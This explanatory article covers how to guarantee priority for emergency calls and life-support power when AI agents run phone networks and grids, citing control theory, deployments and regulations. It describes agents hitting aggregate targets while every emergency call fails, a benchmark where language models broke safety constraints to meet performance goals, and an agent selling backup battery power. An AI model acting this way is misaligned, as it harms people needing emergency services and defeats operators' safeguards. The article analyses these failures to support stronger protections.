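# Guaranteeing priority for emergency and essential services when AI agents run phone networks and power grids

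## What is a priority guarantee, and how can an optimizing agent break it?

Phone networks and power grids are shared infrastructure, meaning that many people draw on the same limited capacity. A mobile cell, the area covered by one set of antennas, can carry only so many calls at once, and a grid can deliver only as much power as its generators produce and its lines can carry. There is enough for everyone on most days. When there isn't, rules put certain uses first, such as emergency calls and the power supply to a hospital or to a home where someone is on life support. These uses are called protected services. A priority guarantee is a promise that a protected service will get what it needs in every situation covered by a set of stated assumptions.

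An optimizing agent is software that chooses actions to raise a numerical measure, such as the share of calls that connect. It may be a controller that learned by trial and error, or a language model working towards a target that an operator wrote in plain words. Several agents can share one network. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) sketches a mobile network with three. One saves energy by switching off radio equipment when traffic is low, one forecasts traffic and requests more capacity, and one monitors service quality. A priority guarantee can fail even if all three agents are well built.

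### The decision model

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers describe such agents with much the same model. Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, …, T. At each step the infrastructure is in some state, the agent takes an action, and events outside the agent's control add a disturbance. Together these fix the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

| Symbol | Meaning | In a phone network | In a power grid |
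|---|---|---|---|
| sₜ | state | calls in progress, free channels | demand, generation, switch positions |
| aₜ | action | admit a call, switch off a transmitter | disconnect a feeder (a line serving a group of customers) |
| wₜ | disturbance | new calls, failed equipment | a generator fault, a sudden drop in wind |
| π | policy, the rule that picks aₜ from sₜ | call admission rule | switching rule |
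| r(sₜ, aₜ) | reward for the step | calls connected, energy saved | customers supplied |
| c(sₜ, aₜ) | cost: harm to the protected service | emergency calls that fail | protected sites without power |

The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, E[r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T, a_T)], where E is the average over all randomness. A constraint is a condition on the cost c. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), the agent maximizes reward only among the policies that satisfy the constraint.

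The function f represents how the infrastructure actually behaves. Designers have only a world model, which describes the infrastructure and its possible disturbances and contains errors. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes those errors in wₜ along with outside events, so a "disturbance" can be a storm or a wrong number in the model.

### How every emergency call can fail at a 99.9% success rate

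Suppose a network handles 1,000,000 calls in a day, including 1,000 emergency calls. If all the emergency calls fail and all the others succeed, the success rate is 999,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 99.9%. An agent instructed to keep the rate above 99.5% has still met its target, which allows almost 5,000 failures.

This can happen without malice or a software error. The target doesn't distinguish between callers, so an emergency call counts for one millionth of the total, like any other call. Raising the target to 99.95% would still allow half the emergency calls to fail. Telling the agent to maximize the success rate can make things worse. If the operator reserves channels for emergencies, and releasing them would let 1,001 more ordinary calls through but cause 1,000 emergency calls to fail, the agent gains one successful call overall by releasing them.

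Regulators use measures of this type. TRAI's *Performance of QoS Parameters for Cellular Mobile Service Providers* (2024), a report from India's telecom regulator, includes the call set-up success rate among its network measures. India has since moved key quality measures from averages to percentiles to detect problems better, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Mandates Stricter QoS Standards for Indian Telecom Providers, Effective October 2024*. A percentile taken across cells can expose a district with poor service that a national average would hide. In the September 2025 outage at the Australian operator Optus, emergency-call monitoring pooled data from the whole country and so could not show a regional fault, according to the independent review discussed in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). But a percentile would miss the failure in the example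 if emergency callers were evenly spread, because every cell would report 99.9%.

Power grids have the same problem, with minutes in place of calls. The usual measure is the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI). *Asset-Normalized Distribution Reliability Budget Optimization Using Historical Outage Benefits and Work-Type Learning* (2026) gives the formula from the engineering standard IEEE 1366, which divides the total minutes that customers spent without power by the number of customers. If a grid has 1,000,000 customers and the 1,000 who have life-support equipment at home lose power for ten hours, that adds 600,000 customer-minutes and raises SAIDI by 0.6 minutes.

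The standard's statistics for normal operation also exclude the worst days, those whose SAIDI exceeds exp(α + 2.5β), where α and β are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of daily SAIDI. This is sensible for judging routine maintenance, but an agent scored only on the remaining days gets no credit for protecting a hospital during a catastrophe.

Concentric Energy Advisors' *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (2026) recommends two finer measures from the same standard, because improving averages can hide places where supply stays poor. The first counts customers with repeated interruptions, and the second counts customers with long ones. The second would register the 1,000 homes as 0.1% of customers, but it would not show that these were the homes with ventilators. To see that, the operator has to measure the protected service separately.

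Even then, putting the rule in an agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 language models in scenarios where a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models reached at least 25%. When asked afterwards, some models judged their own conduct unethical. The rates will differ for models newer than those of late 2025, but the spread matters more here than the level because it shows that compliance with an instruction depends on which model is used.

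Agents can also cause harm together when each behaves well. In Belter and Głąbowski's example, the energy agent decides to switch off a carrier, a band of radio frequencies that a cell uses. The decision is sound because traffic is low, the remaining capacity is sufficient and no other agent needs the carrier. The forecasting agent then predicts a surge in traffic and requests more capacity from the same equipment. If the energy agent still switches off the carrier, callers will have less capacity than either agent had planned for. If emergency calls fail as a result, no single decision explains the failure.

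### Reservation, preemption, penalty and hard constraint

Operators and designers have four basic tools. A reservation keeps capacity free for the protected service even while the network refuses other users. Preemption takes capacity back from a lower-priority user who already has it. A penalty lowers the agent's score when the agent harms the protected service. A hard constraint forbids the harmful action whatever the gain.

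A guarantee usually needs both a rule for the channels and wires, such as reservation or preemption, and a rule for what the agent may choose, such as a penalty or hard constraint. Five reserved channels protect nobody if the agent may lend them out whenever that improves its score. A penalty still allows the agent to fail an emergency call if it gains enough by doing so. If the penalty is 500 points per failed call, an action that fails one call and gains 501 points elsewhere can still be the best one available. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article on runtime safety checks, notes that penalties during training don't ensure that an agent will avoid unsafe actions, even when it acts on the best of what it has learned.

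Hard constraints need an accurate model, and they waste capacity by making the agent cautious. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore recommends them where a single violation is catastrophic, as with voltage limits in power systems, and finds penalties adequate where the system can recover from a violation. Emergency calls need a hard constraint by that test, because the caller may not recover from a failed call even though the network recovers in seconds.

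### Four strengths of guarantee

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) grades guarantees at three levels (hard, probabilistic, and merely encouraged), while Wachi and colleagues list seven formulations. Most promises about infrastructure have one of four strengths. Below, c(sₜ, aₜ) is the number of emergency calls that fail in step t, and W is the set of admissible disturbances, those the promise covers.

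The strongest promise holds in every admissible case:

c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 for all t ≤ T, for every sequence w₀, …, w_T with each wₜ in W

This guarantee does not depend on probabilities. It must hold for any disturbance W allows, including hostile ones; *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* models the environment as an opponent in a two-player game. It must also account for future states because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, if all of a cell's channels are full of ordinary calls and it cannot preempt them, no emergency call has failed yet, but the next one will fail whatever the agent does.

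Slightly weaker is a promise with probability one:

P(c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 for all t ≤ T) = 1

A promise that holds with probability one needs a probability distribution P over disturbances as well as a list of them. If the list is finite and P gives every entry some chance of occurring, this is equivalent to a promise that holds for every disturbance on the list. Otherwise, the first promise can hold when the second doesn't. For example, a phone that redials forever, with an even chance of connecting each time, eventually gets through with probability one, yet an endless run of failures remains possible. In practice, the first promise also depends on where P comes from. Engineers may estimate it from years of equipment faults, but that distribution doesn't describe the behavior of someone who cuts two cables on purpose.

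Most engineering promises allow a small probability of failure, δ. They come in two versions that are easy to confuse:

per attempt: P(an emergency call connects) ≥ 1 − δ

per period: P(c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 for all t ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ

Let δ be 0.001. If calls fail independently, a network that just meets the per-attempt promise has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%, of handling 1,000 emergency calls in a day without a failure. To promise a day without failures with probability 99.9%, the operator needs a failure chance of roughly one in a million per call. The promise must also cover a finite period because, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* observes, an event with a small chance at every step becomes certain over unlimited time.

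Assuming that failures are independent is optimistic, because infrastructure failures cluster. A network where all calls connect on 999 days out of 1,000 and every emergency call fails on the remaining day would meet both promises at δ = 0.001. So an operator who accepts δ should also state how many people a single failure may affect. The probability must also refer to emergency calls alone, because a probability taken over all calls is just the 99.9% success rate again.

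The weakest of the four limits only the long-run average:

(1/T) × E[c(s₀, a₀) + … + c(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)] ≤ d as T grows without limit

If the limit d is one failed emergency call a day, a year with 365 failures on one day and none on the other 364 still meets it. Limits on expected cost are standard in constrained Markov decision processes, the usual framework for training agents under constraints. Schoellig and colleagues describe these limits as replacing strict guarantees with average or probabilistic ones.

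How much weaker such a limit is depends on the number chosen. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats a limit on summed cost as a more lenient form of a probability constraint, while *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a tight enough limit implies one. Both are right. Let N be the number of steps in a period at which something goes wrong. The chance that anything goes wrong cannot exceed the expected value of N, so P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N], and holding E[N] below δ delivers the per-period promise. A limit of one on E[N] promises nothing, because every probability is at most one. A network can also meet the per-period promise without holding E[N] below δ. If the 1,000 emergency calls come at separate steps, the network with one disastrous day in 1,000 meets the promise at δ = 0.001, but its E[N] is one, which is 1,000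 times δ.

Otherwise, the guarantees run from strongest to weakest. A guarantee that holds in every admissible case also holds with probability one, provided that the disturbances that occur lie in W. A guarantee that holds with probability one also holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any δ. If each attempted emergency call succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected share of failed calls is at most δ. In general, none of these implications holds in reverse.

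### What "inviolable" can mean

Each of these promises depends on W or P. Brunke and colleagues argue that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem statement. A designer can therefore make almost any guarantee true by shrinking W. If W contains only quiet days with working equipment, a network with no emergency provision may meet the guarantee, so anyone offered one should first ask what W contains.

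W must also include the actions of other agents. When the energy agent switches off a carrier, that is a disturbance like any other to the agent that admits calls. If W leaves out such actions, the guarantee lapses the first time the energy agent takes one.

In some situations, no policy can keep the guarantee. If a cell has 100 channels and 140 people in it dial the emergency number at once, 40 of them will not get through on that cell. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that where no safe action exists, the practical course is to lower the requirement. "Inviolable" can therefore mean that the agent never sacrifices the service for reward, but not that the service survives earthquakes and cut cables. Under this definition, if some policy keeps c at zero for every disturbance in W, the agent's policy does so too, whatever the reward r.

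An outage that looks like a physical failure can be the result of a trade the agent made earlier. Suppose the operator's W includes mains failures of up to four hours, and a phone mast has batteries to cover them. An agent runs the batteries down to sell power to the grid at a good price. The mains then fail for three hours and the mast stops working. The engineers on site find a power cut and flat batteries, which most people would call a physical failure, but the agent broke the guarantee when it sold the power. If the batteries had been full and the mains had failed for eight hours, callers would still have lost service once the batteries ran out, but the guarantee would have been intact because W does not include a mains failure that long.

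## What do AI agents control in phone networks and power grids today, and which AI laws apply?

Machine-learning controllers already adjust parts of mobile networks without a person approving each step. Language-model agents mostly read data, diagnose faults and suggest changes, and most AI on power grids still advises a human operator. The EU's main legal duties for AI used as a controller start in December 2027, and US guidance is voluntary. Neither requires operators to guarantee priority for emergency and essential services.

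### Radio controllers and their time scales

The radio side of a mobile network consists of antennas, base stations and the software that shares out their capacity. Manufacturers long sold these as one closed package. O-RAN, an industry architecture with open interfaces, lets an operator add control software from other companies. That software runs on a RAN Intelligent Controller (RAN stands for radio access network), which has a slow part and a fast part. Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, describe the division of work:

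| Controller | Time scale | Control programs | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time controller | more than 1 second | rApps | network-wide policies such as energy saving; training of models |
| Near-real-time controller | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | xApps | steering traffic, aiming antenna beams, reducing interference |
| Scheduler | microseconds to milliseconds | part of the base station | giving each phone its share of the spectrum |

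According to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026), outside software can use these programs to influence how a network allocates radio capacity and when it hands a phone over from one cell to the next. Both can affect emergency callers. If an xApp moves 200 phones from a crowded cell to a neighboring one, it may fill the second cell just before someone there calls for an ambulance. An rApp's energy-saving policy may already have reduced the number of channels in that cell.

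People can't approve such actions one at a time. If an engineer needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop the xApp, an xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds will have taken 3,000 actions by then. At the slow end of the range, one action a second, it will have taken 30. Engineers can decide beforehand which xApps may run and within what limits, but only other software can veto a single action.

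Gajjar and Shah describe the AI in current O-RAN deployments as narrow models, each trained for one task. These models are optimizing agents in the simplest sense because each raises one number, such as the amount of data a cell carries per unit of spectrum.

### Language-model agents in phone networks

The telecom industry measures automation on a scale from TM Forum, a trade association. At level 0, people do all the work. At level 1, software carries out repetitive tasks that staff have set up, and at level 2 it runs some parts of the network by itself under fixed conditions. Level 3 software also adapts to changing conditions within one part of the network, and level 4 software predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts. At level 5, the network runs itself entirely. The scale measures how much work people still do, not whom the network serves first, so a network that drops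 emergency calls could still be rated level 5.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in network and IT operations, offers a more useful scale for this purpose. It defines each level of autonomy by the tools the agent may use to read data, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass. A gate can be a human approval, an automatic policy check, or a check on an invariant, a condition that must stay true after every change. It can also be a rule that the operator tries a change on a small part of the network first and reverses it if problems follow.

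At the lowest level, an agent only retrieves and summarizes information. At a higher level, it may draft a configuration change but has no permission to apply it, so whoever applies the change can veto it. At the top level, the agent makes changes continuously and checks the results itself, so only the gates can block a change.

Bilal and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 28, 2026, found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run a closed loop, meaning that they act, measure the result and act again. The survey also separates evidence about a gate, such as a program that checks network configurations, from evidence about an agent working behind it. Such a program may have a long record of catching engineers' mistakes, but that record doesn't show that a language-model agent will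 use it successfully.

Gajjar and Shah propose a larger role for language models. They accept that these models are too slow to schedule radio traffic, since producing an answer often takes hundreds of milliseconds. Their design puts a large model in the non-real-time controller and smaller ones in the near-real-time controller. A trained scheduler would still make the millisecond decisions, but the small models would rewrite its reward function and operating limits as conditions change. This design is a proposal, but their reported experiment tests an agent that checks network logs against test specifications.

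The plan to let a language model rewrite the scheduler's limits is a problem for any priority guarantee. Suppose one limit keeps five channels free for emergency calls. The scheduler may obey this hard constraint perfectly, but if a language model is allowed to lower it to two channels on a busy evening, the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. Gajjar and Shah list verification of the models' output among the research still to do. Until that is done, the operator would have to prevent the model from changing the emergency limit.

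### Agents that advise grid operators

Grid companies have been slower to use AI in live operations. CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, a policy paper from a Washington think tank, describes AI on the US grid as still at the pilot stage and cites International Energy Agency surveys of grid operators. In those surveys, 70% of operators used AI to manage and plan equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand, and they preferred software that advises them.

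California's grid operator, CAISO, has moved beyond a pilot and uses AI agents to review outage requests, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that supplies the system, and reports what a CAISO speaker presented at an engineering conference in 2026. Power companies file outage requests to get permission to take a generator or line out of service. CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new requests a day, which take staff about 40 hours to review. Each night, the agents analyze more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies, and human reviewers keep the final say.

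Reviewers can reject the agents' recommendations, but that doesn't protect against problems the agents fail to flag. For example, two maintenance crews might each ask to disconnect one of a hospital's two supply lines on the same day. If the nightly report misses the overlap, the reviewer has to find it unaided. When asked about missed events, the conference speakers recommended comparing AI results with classical methods and described human reviewers as a second line of defense. Reviewers can catch missed events only if they still carefully check requests the agents have passed, but the agents save time partly by reducing how much reviewers check.

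GridMind, an assistant for control-room staff, is still a research system. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested it on standard grid models. The paper *GridMind* describes several agents that run established engineering programs and explain the results in plain language. One schedules power production, for example, and another simulates a hurricane to see which equipment might fail. The numbers come from those programs, and the system verifies them before showing them to the user. Operators decide whether to follow the advice, so an error in it can affect customers only if an operator acts on it.

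### Software that acts on the grid itself

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, another US government laboratory, have built a controller that keeps voltage steady without waiting for an operator. It adjusts inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Shein (2026) reports in *Sandia Labs working to boost a resilient grid with AI* that the team has tested it in the laboratory with real grid hardware and demonstrated it at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. The team is now working to bring it into regular use.

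The controller must stay within equipment limits and operating constraints, and Shein describes nothing else that can block a single action. A human veto would make little sense because conditions change from second to second. The controller manages voltage and doesn't choose which customers to disconnect, but poor voltage can stop sensitive equipment even while the power is on.

Grid-Agent, a set of language-model agents from the University of Toronto and Concordia University, chooses whose supply to cut, but only in simulation. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) call it an exploration and not a finished product. When voltages or line loads leave their permitted range, a planning agent proposes a remedy. Its instructions rank switching lines first, using batteries second and reducing customers' supply last. A second agent carries out the plan on a copy of the simulated grid,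 and a validator agent then approves or reverses the result.

The validator checks for three kinds of violation: voltages out of range, overloaded lines, and parts of the grid cut off from the rest. Reducing a hospital's supply doesn't count as a violation. If the hospital is on the list of customers whose supply the agents may reduce, a plan that cuts its power by a third can pass, as long as the cut is within the permitted maximum and the voltages recover. The agents can't deliberately reduce supply to a hospital that isn't on the list, so in this design the hospital's protection depends on a list that someone wrote before the agents started. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model can consider critical customers in its reasoning, which may well help, but the validator doesn't enforce this.

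Utilities that want to buy such systems have little basis for judging them. Huffman (2025) reports in *TAIGR* that many suppliers at a 2025 workshop at Idaho National Laboratory acknowledged that the industry had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. The laboratory has since started a testing program for grid AI, which companies can join voluntarily.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance page, these include safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the electricity, gas, heating and water supply. EU law counts public phone networks as digital infrastructure, so whether the Act covers an agent that runs one depends mainly on whether the agent counts as a "safety component".

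The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction could endanger them. The preamble excludes systems meant solely for "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" from the first test, and the provider decides what the intended purpose is. An agent that switches off radio equipment to save energy would fail the first test even if emergency calls depended on the equipment.

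It might still qualify under the second, because people can die when emergency calls fail. But the agent in the 99.9% example, which met its target while every emergency call failed, did what its designers built it to do. The definition doesn't settle whether that is a malfunction. A regulator could reasonably say it is, and the provider could just as reasonably reply that the software worked and the target was wrong.

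The European Commission's examples favor the provider. They do not count AI as high-risk if it optimizes a digital network, predicts its load, forecasts electricity demand or warns a grid control center of a likely outage. They also exclude AI that forecasts grid imbalances, because the link to any harm is not direct, although the Commission accepts that errors in the forecast could affect grid stability. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown does count as high-risk.

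The road examples are stricter. A system that gives some road users priority at traffic lights is classed as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. An agent that blocks the call for an ambulance could do the same harm, so it is hard to see why systems that optimize phone networks should all be exempt.

Draft guidelines from May 2026 narrow the category further. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, but emergency calls can fail while every mast and cable is intact. The government must also have designated the company using the system as a "critical entity", so the same agent could be high-risk at one operator and not at another. The draft predates the new definition, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version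 by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

### What the EU duties require, and from when

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that, for systems that do qualify, the 2026 changes did not alter the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. Article 14 requires that people can override or stop the system. Article 15 requires robustness, for which providers may use backup or fail-safe plans. Article 26 requires companies that use the system to monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it.

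None of these articles requires a priority guarantee. A provider could list failed emergency calls as a foreseeable risk, subtract a penalty from the agent's score for each one, and record that the remaining risk is acceptable. Another could reserve emergency channels that the agent cannot release. Both might comply, although only the second keeps emergency capacity out of the agent's control. The probabilistic thresholds come closest to a guarantee, but the provider chooses them, and a single threshold for all calls would repeat the 99.9% problem. Human oversight adds little protection at the speed of an xApp, which may take thousands of harmful actions before someone presses the stop button.

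Legislators postponed the duties for infrastructure systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

Systems already in use by the new date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, although McCann FitzGerald notes that those used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a supplier lawfully installs one grid controller in November 2027, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

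### US guidance

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has issued four voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, by Wills, summarizes them for plant operators. The principles are that companies should understand AI, consider where its use makes sense, set up governance for it, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

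A fail-safe that shuts equipment off can endanger people who depend on the service. Much industrial equipment is designed to fail to "off" because a stopped machine can't injure anyone, but shutting off a feeder can cut power to a ventilator in someone's home. A utility could follow all four principles and still install a fail-safe that protects its transformers by disconnecting that home.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, but its statements on AI are not binding. The American Public Power Association reports that a NERC white paper describes how growing demands on control-room staff lead many to consider AI. NERC has also told the US Department of Energy that AI can support grid operations and that NERC will monitor the risks, according to Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*.

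Schlottmann adds that AI does not change the companies' basic obligations under NERC's standards. A utility therefore can't excuse a violation by blaming its software, but using AI doesn't give it a new duty to protect a hospital. Any such duty must come from older law, chiefly the rules on emergency calls and on load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep the rest of a grid running.

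## What do the rules promise emergency callers and priority users of phone networks?

The rules for phone networks make two promises. Anyone should be able to reach the emergency services, and certain officials and emergency workers should be able to make calls when a network is too busy to carry everyone's calls. If a warehouse catches fire, the first promise covers the passer-by who reports it, and the second covers the fire chief who then phones the water company to ask for more pressure in the hydrants.

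### Emergency calls in Australia

ACMA, Australia's telecom regulator, sets binding rules for emergency calls in its *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2025). The main emergency number is 000, or Triple Zero. Mobile users can also dial 112, and people who are deaf or have difficulty speaking can reach 106 with a text telephone.

A phone company must give its users access to the emergency service, even from a phone that currently has no number. It must also make sure that each emergency call reaches the termination point. For 000 and 112, that is where Telstra, which answers these calls, takes over, and calls must travel there "with the highest priority". The priority rule doesn't cover 106, the text emergency number, so a deaf person typing a request for an ambulance has a right to a connection but no explicit right to priority.

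The duty to maintain the network is weaker, because companies must keep it working only "as far as practicable". They must also either build in backup routes or arrange in writing for other companies to carry the calls.

The duties of access and carriage do not apply when something beyond a company's control seriously affects its technical ability to meet them. ACMA's examples include a power cut at the customer's home, damage to a line by a third party, and a cyberattack that the company took reasonable measures against. The exception in effect defines the admissible disturbances W by describing what falls outside them. A company would struggle to argue that its own agent's decision was beyond its control. In the earlier example of the phone mast with flat batteries, the operator had control over the sale of the battery power, even if it had none over the mains failure.

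The carriage duty requires phone companies to deliver every emergency call but leaves the method to them. The Triple Zero Custodian's *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026), a consultation paper from the government office that oversees the service, calls this an outcomes-based requirement. It notes that Australia has no specific performance standards for the networks that carry emergency calls, and that phone companies have no duty to report regularly on how well they deliver them. Telstra's answering service, by contrast, must meet and report on standards for speed and reliability. In April 2026 the Custodian asked ACMA to order the three mobile operators to provide data on call delivery. ACMA can still enforce the duty after a failure, and Cyber Daily reports that ACMA is suing Optus Mobile over alleged breaches.

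### Emergency calls in the European Union

The EU's communications code is a directive, so it binds governments, which then bind companies through national law. *Article 108 Availability of services* requires governments to ensure the "fullest possible availability" of voice and internet services during a catastrophic breakdown. For emergency calls, they must ensure that voice providers take "all necessary measures" to keep access uninterrupted.

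Article 109 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) specifies what access to emergency services must include. Calls to 112 must be free and must reach the most appropriate answering center, which must receive the caller's location without delay. People with disabilities must have equivalent access.

Neither article explicitly gives emergency calls priority over ordinary ones. A regulator could argue that priority is a "necessary measure" in any cell that fills up. That seems the better reading, but the EU's rule doesn't state it explicitly, as Australia's does.

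A proposed Digital Networks Act would replace the code. According to EENA (2026), an association that campaigns for better emergency communications, the proposal largely keeps the existing duties and adds mandatory testing before significant network changes. If it becomes law, operators that use agents will need to know what counts as significant, because an agent might make hundreds of small changes in a night, none of which would trigger a test by itself.

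### Who gets priority in the United States

The US gives officials priority on mobile networks through the Wireless Priority Service. The Department of Homeland Security runs it through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules. The FCC's *Review of Rules and Requirements for Priority Services* (2022) reports more than 606,000 authorized users. Phone companies choose whether to take part, but those that do must follow the rules, which rank users in five levels.

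| Level | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executive leaders and policy makers | the president, governors, mayors, a few technicians essential to restoring mobile networks |
| 2 | Disaster response and military command | emergency operations coordinators, National Guard leaders |
| 3 | Public health, safety and law enforcement | police, firefighters, ambulance crews, hospital staff |
| 4 | Public services, utilities and public welfare | staff of power, water and phone companies, financial services staff |
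| 5 | Disaster recovery | people who run shelters or assess damage in detail |

The lists are not exhaustive. CISA's *Wireless Priority Service Eligibility*, which uses older criteria, also puts school district officials at level 3 and chemical industry responders at level 4. Applicants apply through their state or a federal agency, and Homeland Security decides.

Priority depends on the person's job, so a hospital manager's call to order blood has the same rank as a routine call by that manager. The network also can't tell why someone is calling an emergency number. Australia's definition of an emergency call requires the caller to be seeking help with a time-critical event, but the network can detect only the number dialed, so it has to treat an accidental call to 000 as genuine.

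### What the FCC permits and what CISA offers

The FCC allows a priority call to cut off other communications in progress or lower their quality. The person who loses the connection doesn't have to consent. Homeland Security had asked for this permission only for voice calls at priority levels 1 and 2. AT&T objected that naming two levels might imply a ban for the rest, and the FCC extended the permission to all five. A shelter manager at level 5 may therefore cut off an ordinary caller, but no priority user may cut off a 911 call.

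The FCC permits companies to offer preemption but doesn't require it, and it left the details to their contracts with the government. CISA's description of the service, *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)*, states that priority calls do not preempt calls in progress. Priority calls go ahead of ordinary calls that haven't connected yet, and companies use the five levels to rank priority users against each other only in extreme congestion.

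CISA also gives a success rate of 95%. If this is a promise for each attempt, δ is 0.05, and a fire chief who makes ten calls has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten connect, assuming failures are independent. But CISA doesn't say which calls the figure covers. If it includes calls made in ordinary weeks, 95 successes in those weeks and five failures during one flood would also give 95%. The FCC decided in 2022 not to require companies to file performance data, although Homeland Security already collects this data.

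### How a mobile network ranks calls

Both promises rely on settings in the 4G and 5G standards set by 3GPP, an international body. The first setting, access barring, reduces the number of phones that request a connection. A crowded cell broadcasts a number p between 0 and 1 and a waiting time T. Before an ordinary call, each phone draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below p, the phone may request a connection. Otherwise it waits for a random time between 0.7T and 1.3T and draws again. With p = 0.2 and T = 16 seconds, about 200 of 1,000 phones may request a connection immediately, and the others wait between 11 and 21 seconds before drawing again.

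Emergency calls have a separate barring setting, so an operator can let them through while barring other calls. The 5G standards also give subscribers to priority services their own access identity, which an operator can exempt from barring.

Once a phone has asked for a connection, the network looks at three more settings. The first is a priority level from 1 to 15, with 1 the highest. (These levels are separate from the five in the US scheme.) The other two are flags, settings that are either on or off. One determines whether a call may take capacity from others, and 3GPP calls it preemption capability. The other determines whether a call may lose its capacity to others, and 3GPP calls it preemption vulnerability. Call A can preempt call B only if

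A has a higher priority than B, A's capability flag is on, and B's vulnerability flag is on.

The operator chooses the values. Here is one possible choice for a US network:

| Type of call | Priority level | May take capacity | May lose capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 call | 1 | yes | no |
| Priority call | 3 | no | no |
| Ordinary call | 10 | no | yes |

With these settings, the difference between what the FCC permits and what CISA offers is one flag. If the operator changes "no" to "yes" in the middle row, a priority call can cut off an ordinary call, but not a 911 call, because the last column protects 911 calls whatever the other settings are. Like the five reserved channels in the earlier scheduler example, this protection lasts only as long as no agent can change the setting.

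### Two calls in a full cell

Suppose a stand collapses at a stadium. The local cell has room for 100 calls, all of it taken by ordinary callers, and hundreds more people are trying to connect. The operator uses the settings above. A spectator dials 911:

1. The phone recognizes the number and labels its request as an emergency.
2. It checks the barring information. The cell is holding back ordinary calls but not emergency calls, so the phone goes ahead.
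3. It sends its request on a radio channel that all phones share for this purpose. Requests can collide, in which case the phone tries again. Barring helps here because fewer ordinary phones are sending requests.
4. The base station has no free capacity. It compares the settings, ends an ordinary call and gives the capacity to the spectator.
5. The network carries the call to the emergency answering center, where it may still have to wait for a free call-taker.

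If the operator had left the 911 call's capability flag off, the base station couldn't have ended an ordinary call in step 4. The spectator would have had to wait until someone hung up or the phone found another cell.

A fire chief at the stadium then calls a hospital:

1. The chief dials the code *272 before the hospital's number, which tells the network that this is a priority call.
2. The operator has exempted priority subscribers from barring, so the phone goes ahead.
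3. The request uses the same shared radio channel and can also collide with others. The FCC allows companies to offer priority signaling, which helps the network detect a priority phone despite the congestion.
4. The cell is full, and the chief's call can't take capacity from a call in progress. It waits ahead of all the ordinary callers. If calls last two minutes on average, one of the 100 ends about every 1.2 seconds, so the wait is short. With ten other priority callers in front, it is about 13 seconds.
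5. The call still has to cross other networks to reach the hospital. CISA recommends combining the service with a companion scheme that gives priority on the public telephone network.

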